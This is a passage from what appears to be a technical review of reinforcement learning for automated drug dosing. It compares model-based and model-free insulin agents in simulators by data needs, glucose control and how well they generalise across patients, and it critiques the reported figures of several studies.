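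The planner failed completely in adolescent 2 because its four-hour horizon ended before the early-morning lows that its dinner doses caused. Later plans covered more of the night, but by then the planner could only withhold further insulin. The virtual patients also never ate to correct a low, though real people usually do.

The researchers give the same explanation for the planner's poor results in children 2 and 3. Deep Q-learning has no such cut-off because it learns a value that includes all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less. This may be why it completed more than half of its days in adolescent 2. The planner's failure came from one setting, so it is weak evidence about planning with a patient model in general.

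Completing a day is also a very low standard. A person could spend hours at 30 or 500 mg/dL, both dangerous levels, without ending the run. The planner completed every day in child 1 but kept glucose in range only 59.6% of the time. In adult 1 it completed 96.7% of days, with 56.8% of the time in range. Time in range covers only the last ten completed days, so it leaves out the days with the worst control.

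### A stronger model-free agent

Deep Q-learning is an old method, and a newer one did much better. In *Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared a recurrent version of soft actor-critic, a model-free method that can choose any dose within a range, with a model predictive controller on ten virtual adults in the UVA/Padova simulator.

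Lv and colleagues ran each two-day test 20 times per adult. In some tests the adults ate meals of 45 to 60 grams of carbohydrate, at either fixed or varying times. In others they ate meals of 85 to 100 grams, more than in any meal used to train the agent. Every test was run both with and without meal announcements. A run failed if glucose fell below 39 mg/dL or rose above 400 mg/dL.

They also trained the agent in two ways. One used ample data from the adult it would treat. The other trained it on other virtual patients, then adjusted it using about six days of data from the new patient.

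| Result in ten virtual adults | Model predictive control | Agent, ample data | Agent, about six days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests: 70–180 mg/dL | 79.6% | 83.5% | 79.9% |
| All tests: below 70 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| Large unannounced meals: 70–180 mg/dL | 57.8% | 60.3% | 51.5% |
| Large unannounced meals: below 70 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10.3% |
| Large unannounced meals: completed runs | 100% | 100% | 80% |

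With ample data, the agent had a higher time in range than the controller in all six combinations of meals and announcements, although the difference was not statistically significant for large unannounced meals. The agent had trained on the same adult it was treating, whereas the controller relied on a model that Lv and colleagues describe as poorly adapted to the individual. The comparison therefore gave the model-free agent the advantage that the PK/PD model had in the warfarin trial.

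With only six days of data from the new patient, most of that advantage disappeared. The agent still did slightly better than the controller on ordinary meals at varying times, with 79.8% of time in range against 77.0% when nobody announced the meals. But on large unannounced meals it caused severe lows, and a fifth of the runs failed. Time below 70 mg/dL averaged 10.3% with a standard deviation of 23.4 percentage points, so a few patients probably had most of the lows.

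The controller's safety may not have come from its patient model, because its calculations also included safety constraints on insulin delivery. Lv and colleagues did not test the agent with the same constraints, so their results do not show how much of the difference the constraints would have removed.

### A model borrowed from another patient

In the newest comparison, a 2026 study, Basu and colleagues examined whether a model of one patient can help an agent learn to treat another. They first grouped virtual patients in the UVA/Padova simulator by their response to insulin. They set each patient's glucose at 100 mg/dL, gave one small dose of insulin without food, and measured how quickly glucose then rose to 120 mg/dL. A slow rise meant that the patient was sensitive to insulin.

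They then trained a neural network to predict glucose in one reference patient, using 10,000 simulated runs. A new patient's agent started with this network and kept adjusting it to that patient's data. At every step, the agent used the network to simulate the next 45 minutes and trained its Q-values on both the simulated and actual outcomes.

The agent chooses each dose without forecasting, so it is model-free in use. The study therefore compares training a Q-learning agent with and without a patient model.

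The borrowed model helped only when the two patients responded to insulin in similar ways. A model of adult 3 helped an agent learn to treat adult 6, who was in the same group. It gave little benefit for adult 8, who was in another group. A model of adult 2, who was in the same group as adult 8, did help. Basu and colleagues saw similar patterns in children and adolescents. If no similar patient is available, they recommend learning from the new patient alone.

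A policy trained on the reference patient worked well at first when applied to the new patient without further learning, but agents that learned from the new patient eventually overtook it. Agents did consistently worse when they left a borrowed glucose model unchanged than when they adjusted it.

These findings come from learning curves averaged over three training runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The best agents were also far from usable. Each simulation ended when glucose left the 70 to 200 mg/dL range, and in adult 6 the agent with the borrowed model lasted an average of 6.8 hours. A conventional dosing schedule lasted 3.5 hours, but Basu and colleagues gave it the reference patient's settings instead of adult 6's own.

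## How much data does each approach need?

Researchers usually report training in steps or episodes, which makes it hard to see how long a person would be treated by an agent that is still learning. Counting *patient-days* makes this clearer, where one patient-day is one day of treatment for one real or virtual person. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Blood Glucose Control*, for example, the planner trained for at most 200 patient-days and the deep Q-network for at most 1,000, or about 2.7 years. The actual totals were lower because some of the one-day runs ended early.

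The length of a step also depends on the drug. A million steps take about 9.5 years if an agent doses insulin every five minutes, and about 2,700 years if it doses warfarin once a day. The training budgets below are all for insulin.

### What theory predicts

A patient model can learn more from each measurement than a value function can, because it uses the size of the change in glucose and not just the resulting score.

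Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, worked out the size of this advantage for a problem simple enough to analyse mathematically. In linear-quadratic control, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action, plus random noise:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t$$

The state $x$ consists of $n$ numbers and the action $u$ of $d$ numbers, so $d = 1$ for a single drug. The agent isn't given the matrices $A$ and $B$. The penalty is quadratic, so doubling the distance from the target quadruples it.

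Their model-based method takes random actions, estimates $A$ and $B$ from the results, and computes the best policy as if the estimates were exact. Their model-free method, policy gradient, adds small random variations to its actions and shifts the policy towards the variations that led to lower costs. It learns faster if it can compare each outcome with the value of the state, or if it is given each action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the policy's usual one.

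With either method, the gap to the best possible policy after $N$ practice runs is proportional to $1/N$, so a method whose gap is ten times as large for the same $N$ needs ten times as many runs to perform as well. The last column applies the formulas to one drug, four state variables and runs of $T = 48$ steps.

| Method | Gap to the best policy | Runs needed, relative to model-based |
|---|---|---|
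| Model-based | $nd/N$ | 1 |
| Policy gradient, exact advantages | $nd^2/N$ | 1 |
| Policy gradient, exact values | $Tn^2d/N$ | 192 |
| Policy gradient, neither | $T^2n^3d/N$ | About 37,000 |

The formulas leave out constants, so the ratios are rough. The tie in the second row is unrealistic, because an agent needs $A$ and $B$ to compute exact advantages. Tu and Recht proved that, on the family of problems behind these formulas, no method can beat the model-based one by more than a constant factor.

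Dosing resembles this problem when the patient is close to the target. Small changes in dose then have roughly proportional effects. For example, if an extra half unit of insulin lowers glucose by 20 mg/dL, an extra unit lowers it by about 40. The model predictive controller that Lv and colleagues tested uses linear equations of this kind.

The resemblance no longer holds further from the target. An agent can't give a negative dose to undo an overdose, and glucose below the target is more dangerous than glucose the same amount above it. The formulas in the table also assume that one action can cancel all of the predictable part of the state by the next step, whereas insulin takes hours to work. They also assume that the agent observes the whole state, but a dosing agent gets a noisy reading.

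The model-based method also collects data more easily than it could in a clinic, because it learns from random actions. These are very informative, but nobody would give a patient random doses. The theory gives good reason to expect model-based agents to need less data, but we can't use it to predict how much less they would need for a real drug.

### Why a wrong model can learn faster and end up worse

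Tu and Recht describe a rule of thumb that model-free methods need more data but eventually perform better, because they aren't affected by errors in a model.

Suppose a person needs 2 units of insulin for a meal with 30 grams of carbohydrate, 5 units for 60 grams and 9 units for 90 grams. If the patient model assumes that insulin needs are proportional to carbohydrate, the agent has to estimate only one number. The best fit is about 0.093 units per gram, which gives doses of 2.8, 5.6 and 8.4 units. The agent can get close to these doses after a few meals, and it can also dose a 75-gram meal that the person has never eaten.

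But more meals only make the estimate of 0.093 more precise, so the agent will always give 0.8 units too much for the small meal. A Q-learning agent could eventually learn to give 2, 5 and 9 units, but only after trying several doses many times at each meal size. A more flexible patient model could learn this too, but it would need more data.

The model-free agent has this advantage only if it learns from the real patient, and not from a simulator that makes the same mistake.

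Experiments outside medicine support the first half of the rule better than the second. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 1996, describes a maze with 3,277 positions that Q-learning took 531,000 steps to solve. Dyna, which also learns a model and trains on experience simulated with it, took 62,000 steps but about six times as much computation. *Dyna-Style Reinforcement Learning Modeling and Control of Non-linear Dynamics* (2025) combined the same idea with a modern actor-critic method. The simulated experience sped up training, and agents reached nearly the same final reward with or without it.

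In *DPMPC* (2026), a planner with a learned model outscored soft actor-critic, a model-free method, on all three sets of simulated control tasks, including control of a humanoid robot. Model-based methods therefore don't necessarily perform worse when data are plentiful. However, the simulated robot can generate data through thousands of failures, which isn't possible with a patient.

### Sixteen years of practice per patient

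Fox and colleagues trained a separate insulin agent for each of the 30 virtual patients in the open version of the UVA/Padova simulator. Each agent's input was four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses.

They first tried a deep Q-network, which needs a fixed list of doses to choose from. No practical list covered both the tiny doses needed for most of the day and the large ones needed after meals while still letting the agent explore safely. They switched to soft actor-critic, which doesn't need a list. During training, this method rewards the agent for varying its choices as well as for good glucose control, so it keeps exploring. In testing, the agent stops drawing doses at random.

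They also assigned half of the network's output range to "no insulin", so that it could easily learn to give none. When they removed this feature for one virtual child, the share of ten-day tests that ended in catastrophic failure, which they defined as glucose below 5 mg/dL, rose from 0% to 6.6%. Recovery from that level is very unlikely.

Each agent trained on its own patient for 300 rounds of 20 days, a total of 6,000 patient-days, which Fox and colleagues estimate as 16.5 years. Because performance fluctuated during training, they also checked the agent on ten further days after every round and kept the best version. Their estimate excludes these checks, which add 3,000 patient-days. Agents with less than 1,000 days of training failed catastrophically in more than 17% of the ten-day tests.

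The main comparison was with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a formula used in several commercial insulin systems. It sets the dose from the current distance to the target, the accumulated distance and the rate of change. Fox and colleagues tuned it separately for each virtual patient. They also tested methods that receive each meal's carbohydrate content and use a standard formula for the mealtime bolus.

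| Method | Meals announced | Median risk score | 70–180 mg/dL | Below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID controller | No | 8.86 | 71.7% | 2.0% |
| Agent | No | 6.50 | 72.7% | 0.7% |
| Fixed basal rate, formula boluses | Yes | 8.34 | 71.1% | 2.6% |
| PID controller, formula boluses | Yes | 8.31 | 76.5% | 3.2% |
| Agent, formula boluses | Yes | 4.24 | 77.1% | 0.0% |

The paper's abstract highlights a fall in median risk from 8.34 to 4.24, but both methods in that comparison need meal announcements. The fully automatic agent, which works without them, reduced the risk from 8.86 to 6.50. Its time in range was only one percentage point higher than the PID controller's, and most of the benefit came from less hypoglycaemia.

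The abstract also mentions 2.1 million hours of data, which is the amount of testing for each method (3,000 days for each of the 30 patients) and includes no training. It reports that total time with low glucose fell from 4,610 days to 6, which is hard to reconcile with the detailed results. In a quarter of its ten-day tests, the agent with formula boluses left glucose below 70 for at least 0.9% of the time. Those tests alone account for about 200 days of low glucose.

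Through its long training, the agent learned to react to unannounced meals. It gave most of its post-meal insulin within an hour, while the PID controller took more than 90 minutes. In one virtual adult who ate identical meals every day, more regular mealtimes lowered the agent's risk score by 24% and the PID controller's by 12%. But the study tested no method that planned with a patient model, so it can't show whether a model-based agent would have learned as much from less data.

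### Starting from another patient's agent

A real patient could not supply 16 years of data, so Fox and colleagues also tried transferring agents between patients. They took a fully trained agent from one virtual child, adolescent or adult and continued its training on each of the others in the same age group.

| Training on the new patient | Median risk score | Catastrophic failures |
|---|---|---|
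| None | 10.31 | 0% |
| 200 days | 7.95 | Not stated |
| 1,000 days | 6.83 | 0.22% |

The borrowed agent's risk was at first higher than the PID controller's median of 8.86, but fell below it within 200 days. Even then, the agent beat the controller's median in only 59.6% of the tests. The checks used to pick the best version add ten days per round, bringing the total to 300 days.

Learning from the new patient also introduced failures that the borrowed agent did not have. After 100 days, 0.5% of the ten-day tests ended catastrophically. Fox and colleagues suggest the agents may have learned to dose too aggressively. An agent can therefore improve on average while becoming more dangerous during its first months with a patient.

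Transfer still requires the original 6,000 days of training, but on another patient, who in practice would have to be virtual.

### Later model-free agents

Five years later, a model-free agent achieved much better glucose control with the same order of magnitude of training data. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025) describe the agent in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in each update. The agent receives only the last hour of glucose readings.

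Basic PPO failed to learn the task. Zhao and colleagues added ten technical improvements, such as a bonus for varied choices and a limit on the size of each correction to the network. In one virtual adolescent, the improved agent reached a stable reward of more than 400 a day, out of a possible 480, after about 4,000 one-day episodes. That is up to 11 years of treatment, and the researchers acknowledge that frequent treatment failures during that time would be intolerable.

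PPO needs so much data partly because it normally discards each batch of experience after learning from it. Fox and colleagues' agent stored a million past steps, or more than nine years of readings, and kept reusing them.

Across all 30 virtual patients, the PPO agents had a median time in range of 87.5%, with 0.75% of the time below 70 mg/dL. Zhao and colleagues compare this with the 72.7% that Fox and colleagues reported, but the two studies used different meals. The PPO agents also used a hand-written safety module, which raises the dose when glucose is high or climbing, reduces it at night and stops insulin below 80 mg/dL. The researchers did not test the agents without this module, so it is unclear how much the long training contributed.

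They saw no treatment failures, but they tested each patient for only ten days. Fox and colleagues' agents failed in 0.07% of ten-day tests. At that rate, the chance of seeing any failure in 30 tests would be only about 2%.

Later studies have not generally used less training data. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* trained each agent for 5 million steps on a single virtual patient and describes this as a realistic case of limited patient data. The data come from only one patient, but at the simulator's default of three minutes per step, they would cover more than 28 years.

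Model-free learning can need far less data if the agent has less to learn. The once-a-day agent of Daskalaki and colleagues had only a handful of weights to learn, whereas a deep network has to learn how to respond to every pattern of readings. Evaluation of the once-a-day agent began after only nine days with each virtual patient, while the offline agent in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* used about six months of recorded data per virtual patient.

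### Agents that learn a patient model

In *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) added a learned glucose model to PPO. Once the model's typical error drops below 15 mg/dL, a planner uses the model to simulate the next 30 minutes and find better doses. The PPO agent then learns to imitate those doses.

Both the combined agent and plain PPO trained for 400,000 five-minute steps per virtual patient, or 1,389 days. The combined agent learned faster and ended with a higher time in range in adults (72.5% compared with 70.0%). A standard basal-bolus formula achieved 69.9%, so after almost four years of simulated training the combined agent was less than three percentage points better than the formula. In children, the formula did better than either agent. Huang and colleagues do not report how many patient-days the model saved.

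A more recent planner used a much smaller dataset. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, trained five neural networks to predict glucose and used them to plan an hour ahead. The training data contained 46,353 five-minute steps from virtual patients, or 161 patient-days, plus 37,247 steps from the records of intensive care patients with type 1 diabetes.

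In ten virtual patients, the planner kept glucose in range 77.6% of the time and below 70 mg/dL 3.8% of the time. Without the hospital records, the figures were 75.1% and 4.4%, so most of the performance came from the simulated data. The 20% of patients with the most lows did worse than average, spending 11% of their time below 70 mg/dL.

The planner may have contributed little to these results, however. A safety layer limited the size of each dose and how fast doses could change. In the run that Zhang and colleagues analysed, it altered every dose the planner proposed, by an average of 1.67 units. The system delivered about 46 units a day, or 0.16 units per step, so the average correction was about ten times the average dose. The tests were also short, lasting about a day and a half for each combination of patient and random seed.

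Zhang and colleagues report that their planner beat PPO, but their figures for PPO's time in range conflict. They give it as 23.9%, while their paired comparison implies about 33%. They also do not say how much training PPO received, so the comparison is poor evidence about sample efficiency.

*GUIDE* used real patient records instead of a physiological simulator. The records came from 25 adults with type 1 diabetes and covered about 45 days per person. The first 80% of each person's records, about 36 days, trained a model to predict that person's glucose. The agent then practised on the model's predictions, starting from situations in the remaining records, so the practice required no additional days of patient data.

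The physiology-constrained planner of Cai and colleagues needed the least data, at two days per virtual adult. Both this planner and the agent of Daskalaki and colleagues needed little data because their designers had built so much into them beforehand, although only the planner uses a patient model to choose doses.

The table lists the budgets from largest to smallest. The results are medians for Fox and colleagues and for Zhao and colleagues, and averages for the rest. Small differences between results mean little because the tests used different meals, safety rules and information about food.

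| Method | Source of experience | Patient-days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues, soft actor-critic | Simulator, same patient | 6,000 per patient, plus 3,000 for checks | 72.7% in range, 0.7% below 70 |
| Zhao and colleagues, PPO with safety module | Simulator, same patient | About 4,000 per patient | 87.5% in range, 0.75% below 70 |
| Huang and colleagues, PPO with glucose model | Simulator, same patient | 1,389 per patient | 72.5% in range (adults) |
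| Fox and colleagues, transferred agent | Another patient's agent, then simulator | 1,000 per new patient, plus 500 for checks | 71.9% in range, 1.0% below 70 |
| *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Blood Glucose Control*, deep Q-network | Simulator, same patient | Up to 1,000 per patient | Completed 48% of days |
| *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Blood Glucose Control*, planner | Simulator, same patient | Up to 200 per patient | Completed 76% of days |
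| Zhang and colleagues, planner with safety layer | Simulated data and intensive care records | 161 simulated in total, plus the records | 77.6% in range, 3.8% below 70 |
| *GUIDE*, agent trained on a glucose model | Records of real people | About 45 per person | Nobody received treatment from the agent |
| Daskalaki and colleagues, daily actor-critic | Simulator, same patient | 9 per patient | 96.3% in range (adults), 79.2% (children) |
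| Lv and colleagues, adapted soft actor-critic | Other virtual patients, then the new one | About 6 per new patient, plus earlier training | 79.9% in range, 2.0% below 70 |
| Cai and colleagues, planner for mealtime boluses | Simulator, same patient | 2 per patient | 90.1% in range |

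## How do they cope with differences between patients and changes within one?

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL in a typical patient, by 100 in a sensitive one and by 25 in a resistant one. All three have a glucose of 220 and a target of 120. A rule written for the typical patient gives each of them 2 units. The typical patient reaches 120, the resistant patient falls only to 170, and the sensitive patient drops to 20, which could be fatal.

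A designer can respond in three ways. A *robust policy* is a single rule that is tolerable for everyone. Here it might give one unit for every 100 mg/dL above the target, which brings the sensitive patient to 120, the typical one to 170 and the resistant one to 195. *Feedback* uses the next dose to reduce the remaining error. Under the same rule, the resistant patient gets another 0.75 units and reaches about 176. *Individual learning* changes the rule for each patient. After observing that one unit lowered the resistant patient's glucose by only 25 mg/dL, an agent would give 3 units instead of 0.75 for the remaining 75.

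The dosing rule itself is personalised only if the agent learns about the individual patient. An agent that relies on feedback alone gives patients different doses when their readings differ, but gives two people with the same readings the same dose. The warfarin agent that once raised an INR to 29 relied on feedback alone. A model-based agent usually learns about the individual by updating its patient model, and a model-free agent by continuing to train its policy.

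### Policies that met their targets on one patient only

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng measured what happens when a policy meets a new patient. They used eight algorithms for *safe reinforcement learning*, which maximises reward while keeping a separate cost, such as the risk from extreme glucose, below a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

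Both averages are taken only over the training conditions. A policy can stay within the limit for one patient and violate it for another whose body handles insulin differently.

The virtual patients had type 1 diabetes with a pump, type 2 with a pump, or type 2 without one. For each of these three categories, the researchers trained separate policies for children, adolescents and adults, so each algorithm produced nine policies. They trained each policy on a single patient in one-day runs, then tested it for seven days at a time on the nine other patients in its group, without further learning. The policy received no direct information about insulin sensitivity, absorption or clearance.

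| Algorithm | In range, training patient | In range, new patients | Change (points) | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
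| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

The goals were a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5. On average, every algorithm except PCPO, which never learned the task, met both goals on its training patients and neither on the new ones. Among the other seven, doing better in training helped little with new patients. Their average time in range ranged from 82.8% to 89.4% on the training patients but only from 74.1% to 77.7% on the new ones.

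Training on one patient is a harsh test, and the gap may overstate the harm because the first patient in each group could be easier to control than the others.

### Training one policy on many patients

Varying the patients during training stops the policy from relying on one person's parameters, but it can make the task much harder. Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found this in *DTR-Bench*, an early benchmark for treatment agents. They ran 12 model-free algorithms in a glucose simulator, first with fixed patient parameters and then with parameters that varied across adults, adolescents and children.

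Seven of the 12 algorithms earned a positive total reward when the patient's parameters were fixed, but none did when patients varied. Soft actor-critic, the best algorithm on the fixed patient, fell from 171 to −152. A plain deep Q-network did best on varied patients, but its score of −145 was not far above the −183 of the best of three trivial policies (random doses, no drug and the maximum dose).

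One likely reason is that the agent observed glucose but not the type of patient, and the pump's range was 0 to 30 units an hour for both children and adults. Fox and colleagues avoided part of this problem by scaling doses to each patient's basal rate.

A recurrent agent could in principle use its memory of past responses to infer what kind of patient it is treating, but adding memory did not reliably help. When patients varied, it lowered the deep Q-network's score from −145 to −169 but raised the score of a discrete version of soft actor-critic from −201 to −147.

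The results for cancer were mixed. In a chemotherapy simulator, the best algorithm's reward fell from 371 to 170 when patients varied, and its standard deviation rose from 18 to 375, so some patients did very badly. But in the simulator that combines chemotherapy with radiotherapy, eight of the 12 algorithms scored higher with varied patients than with fixed parameters, perhaps because much the same treatment works for everyone there. This contradicts Luo and colleagues' description of a consistent decline across their simulators.

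### When feedback may be enough

If patients differ only slightly, a fixed policy that reacts to measurements may do well. In *Adaptive Chemotherapy Control under Tumor Heterogeneity via Reinforcement Learning*, Kidane, Motayed and Wang (2026) simulated ten years of treatment for a tumour with 21 groups of cells, ranging from fully sensitive to highly resistant to the drug. They trained two model-free agents, a deep Q-network that chose from seven doses and an actor-critic agent (TD3) that could give any dose within a range. They then tested each policy unchanged on 100 virtual patients, whose growth and drug-sensitivity parameters differed from the standard values by up to 10%.

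| Method | Tumour reduction, standard patient | Average reduction, 100 varied patients |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal-control schedule | 87.7% | Not reported |
| Deep Q-network | 86.9% | 82.8% |
| TD3 | 89.1% | 84.1% |

The agents lost only four or five percentage points, and part of that loss may be unavoidable because some of the varied tumours are harder to treat. The study doesn't compare the agents with an ideal schedule for each patient, which would have shown how much a personal rule could recover. It also gives no results for the fixed schedule on the same 100 patients, so it's unclear how much the feedback helped.

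Kidane and colleagues emphasise a trade-off between TD3's larger tumour reductions and the Q-network's greater consistency. The Q-network was more consistent mainly in the total amount of drug it gave, which varied less between patients. Its tumour reductions varied almost as much as TD3's.

Feedback was unusually easy because both agents received the exact size of all 21 cell groups before each dose, which no clinic could measure. The 10% variation also made it easier, since it is small compared with the fourfold range of daily insulin needs among the UVA/Padova adults.

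### What a shared policy costs

To measure the value of a personal policy, researchers have to test it and a shared policy on the same patients. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) did this for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using 770 virtual patients built from intensive care records. Each virtual patient combines simple physiological equations with a neural network, fitted to one real person's records.

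They set aside 70 of these patients for testing and compared three kinds of policy: an individual policy trained on the test patient's own simulator, a cluster policy trained on a model of ten similar patients, and a population policy trained on a model of 100 patients. They measured organ failure after 96 hours, using a score where lower is better, and how long blood lactate, a warning sign when high, stayed below a safety limit.

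| Policy | Final organ-failure score | Patients who did better than with the population policy | Time with safe lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 5.63 | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Cluster | 6.61 | 71.4% | 91.5% |
| Population | 7.34 | – | 89.2% |

Sharing one policy across patients lowered performance by 1.7 points on average, and grouping similar patients recovered about 0.7 of those points. These figures are for treatment decisions at fixed intervals. The approaches ranked in the same order when the agents could also choose when to intervene.

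A hospital could not achieve the individual result, because that policy was trained without limit on an exact copy of the patient. Even the cluster result required a fitted model of the test patient, which a newly admitted patient lacks, because the researchers put two patients in the same cluster if each patient's model predicted the other patient well. The simulators may also be wrong about treatments that the real person never received, as the tacrolimus models were at new doses.

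The population policy might also have been stronger if it had trained on 100 different patients instead of a single model of the pooled data. Wang and colleagues leave open how an agent could infer a new patient's characteristics from a short history.

### A safety check that adapts to the patient

Kwon and colleagues make this inference with a patient model and leave the policy unchanged. Their program forecasts the effects of the doses the policy favours and makes the dangerous ones less likely to be chosen. The combined system is partly model-based because it predicts the patient's response before each dose.

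The forecasting model has several learned components, which all patients share. Each component predicts its own glucose curve, and the program mixes the curves using weights $w$ that it fits to the individual:

$$w^* = \arg\min_w\ \lVert Gw - y\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here $G$ holds the components' predictions for earlier stretches of the patient's data, and $y$ holds the glucose changes that followed. The $\lambda$ term keeps the weights small, so a few odd readings can't produce an extreme mix.

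Suppose there are two components. For one earlier stretch, they predicted glucose changes of −40 and −10 mg/dL, and the patient's actual change was −25. For another, they predicted −20 and +10, and the actual change was −5. Ignoring $\lambda$, equal weights of 0.5 fit both stretches exactly. If the components predict −60 and −20 for a candidate dose, the program forecasts a fall of 40 mg/dL. The components need no retraining, because only the weights differ between patients.

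What the check does depends on the current glucose:

- Below 60 mg/dL, it blocks insulin and recommends fast carbohydrate, for example 15 grams.
- From 60 to 80, it leaves the policy alone, because small forecasting errors in this zone led to repeated, unnecessary corrections.
- At 80 or above, it makes a dose less likely if the forecast drops below 80 or rises above a ceiling set somewhat under 180.

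In simulation, the model's forecasts over two hours had an average error of 2.8 mg/dL, compared with 3.2 for a similar model without the personal weights. The next table shows how the check affected the seven algorithms that had learned the task.

| Virtual patients | Change in time in range (points) | Average change | Algorithms with more variable glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, pump | −0.2 to +8.1 | +5.2 | 0 of 7 |
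| Type 2, pump | +3.5 to +14.2 | +8.6 | 2 of 7 |
| Type 2, no pump | +0.7 to +11.8 | +4.6 | 3 of 7 |

Across the three kinds of diabetes, the check added an average of about 6 points, compared with a loss of about 10 on new patients. The paper reports an average gain of 6.08 points for type 1 diabetes, but this is close to the average for only the six algorithms that improved. The average for all eight, including PCPO, is 4.5 points.

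The forecast-based check did little to improve a bad policy. It chooses among doses that the policy already favours, so time in range with PCPO stayed at or below about 45%. A simpler safety layer with fixed glucose and insulin limits could do better for PCPO and CUP. With most other algorithms, this simpler layer did worse than the forecast-based check, and it often made glucose control worse than no safety layer. It corrected high glucose aggressively, which caused low glucose, and then recommended food, which raised it again.

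The check made glucose noticeably more variable with three of the algorithms in patients without a pump, and two of those three gained less than one percentage point of time in range. Kwon and colleagues also warn that an unannounced meal or sudden stress could invalidate the forecasts, because the recent data would contain no sign of it.

The proven safety guarantee is that if forecasts rarely exceed the true glucose by more than 10 mg/dL, a dose that passes the 80 mg/dL test will rarely take glucose below 70 mg/dL. This condition is demanding because the model has to be accurate in a new patient, which is uncertain. The guarantee also doesn't cover glucose between 60 and 80 mg/dL, where the check is off, or doses that the policy gives even though the check discourages them.

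### Inferring hidden parameters

The idea of a shared model with a few personal numbers is older. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris introduced it as the *hidden-parameter Markov decision process*, and *Transfer Learning Across Patient Variations with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2016) applied it to patients, on the grounds that starting afresh with each one is ineffective. The next state depends on the current state $s$, the treatment $a$ and a short list of numbers $w_b$ that describes patient $b$:

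$$s' \approx f(s, a, w_b)$$

The function $f$ is the same for everyone, so an agent can learn it from many earlier patients and then estimate only $w_b$ for a new one. Bayesian dosing software does the same when it estimates one person's clearance from a blood test. But pharmacologists write that software's equation in advance and know what clearance means, whereas here the program learns both the function and the meaning of the numbers in $w_b$ from data.

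In the original version, each patient's numbers could only set the weights for mixing a group of learned functions. Training also required every patient to pass through the same states and receive the same treatments, which is impossible with people. *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Killian, Konidaris and colleagues, 2017) removed both restrictions by feeding the numbers into a neural network together with the state and treatment.

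The method was tested on simulated patients with HIV. The agent observed six blood markers and repeatedly chose whether to give one of two classes of drug, both or neither. Each patient had 22 physiological parameters that the agent could not observe, and small changes in them could call for a different treatment plan.

For each new patient, the agent first completed one exploratory course of treatment. It then held the network fixed and adjusted the personal numbers until the predictions matched that patient's responses, before making small adjustments to the network. Finally, it used deep Q-learning on simulated courses from the adapted model to learn a policy that is model-free in use.

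After that single course, the agent had a near-optimal policy. A model trained only on the new patient's data was too inaccurate to be useful. One average model for all patients did better, and the original mixing method did better still, but neither matched the new version. A model-free agent that learned directly from the patient did worse than the new version over the first few courses.

The drawback is that the agent begins the exploratory course with a random policy. Killian and colleagues suggest choosing treatments that help it learn the patient's personal numbers faster, though an informative treatment may also be risky. The researchers also had plenty of data from earlier patients, which would not be available for a new drug.

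Kwon and colleagues' forecasting model, from recent dosing research, takes a similar approach. Its weights play the role of $w_b$, and it infers them from ordinary data without an exploratory course. Its weighted mix resembles the original version that did less well in the HIV simulator, although its components also use the patient's recent history.

### Learning a good starting point

*Meta-learning* prepares an agent to adapt quickly. *User-Adaptive Meta-Learning for Cold-Start Medication Recommendation with Uncertainty Filtering* (2026), which is about choosing medicines, not doses, describes three types. Some methods compare a new case with similar earlier ones, some store past experience in an external memory, and some learn initial settings that need only a few updates.

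Dosing researchers have mostly borrowed the last type. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's settings and $L_i(\theta)$ for its error on patient $i$. One step of learning on that patient gives

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Ordinary training on many patients looks for the $\theta$ with the lowest average $L_i(\theta)$. Meta-learning looks for the $\theta$ with the lowest average $L_i(\theta_i')$, the error after the personal step. The starting policy may therefore be mediocre for everyone, as long as it improves quickly.

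*Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) tested this approach outside medicine, meta-training a policy on six goals and evaluating it on three others. Before any practice on a new goal, the policy succeeded in 75% of attempts, and one well-estimated update raised this to as much as 86%. An agent trained from scratch needed about 2,000 practice runs to match the meta-trained policy before its update. Most of the advantage therefore came from the shared starting policy, and adapting to each goal added less. This comparison leaves out the data used for meta-training, so the method saves data overall only if enough new agents use it.

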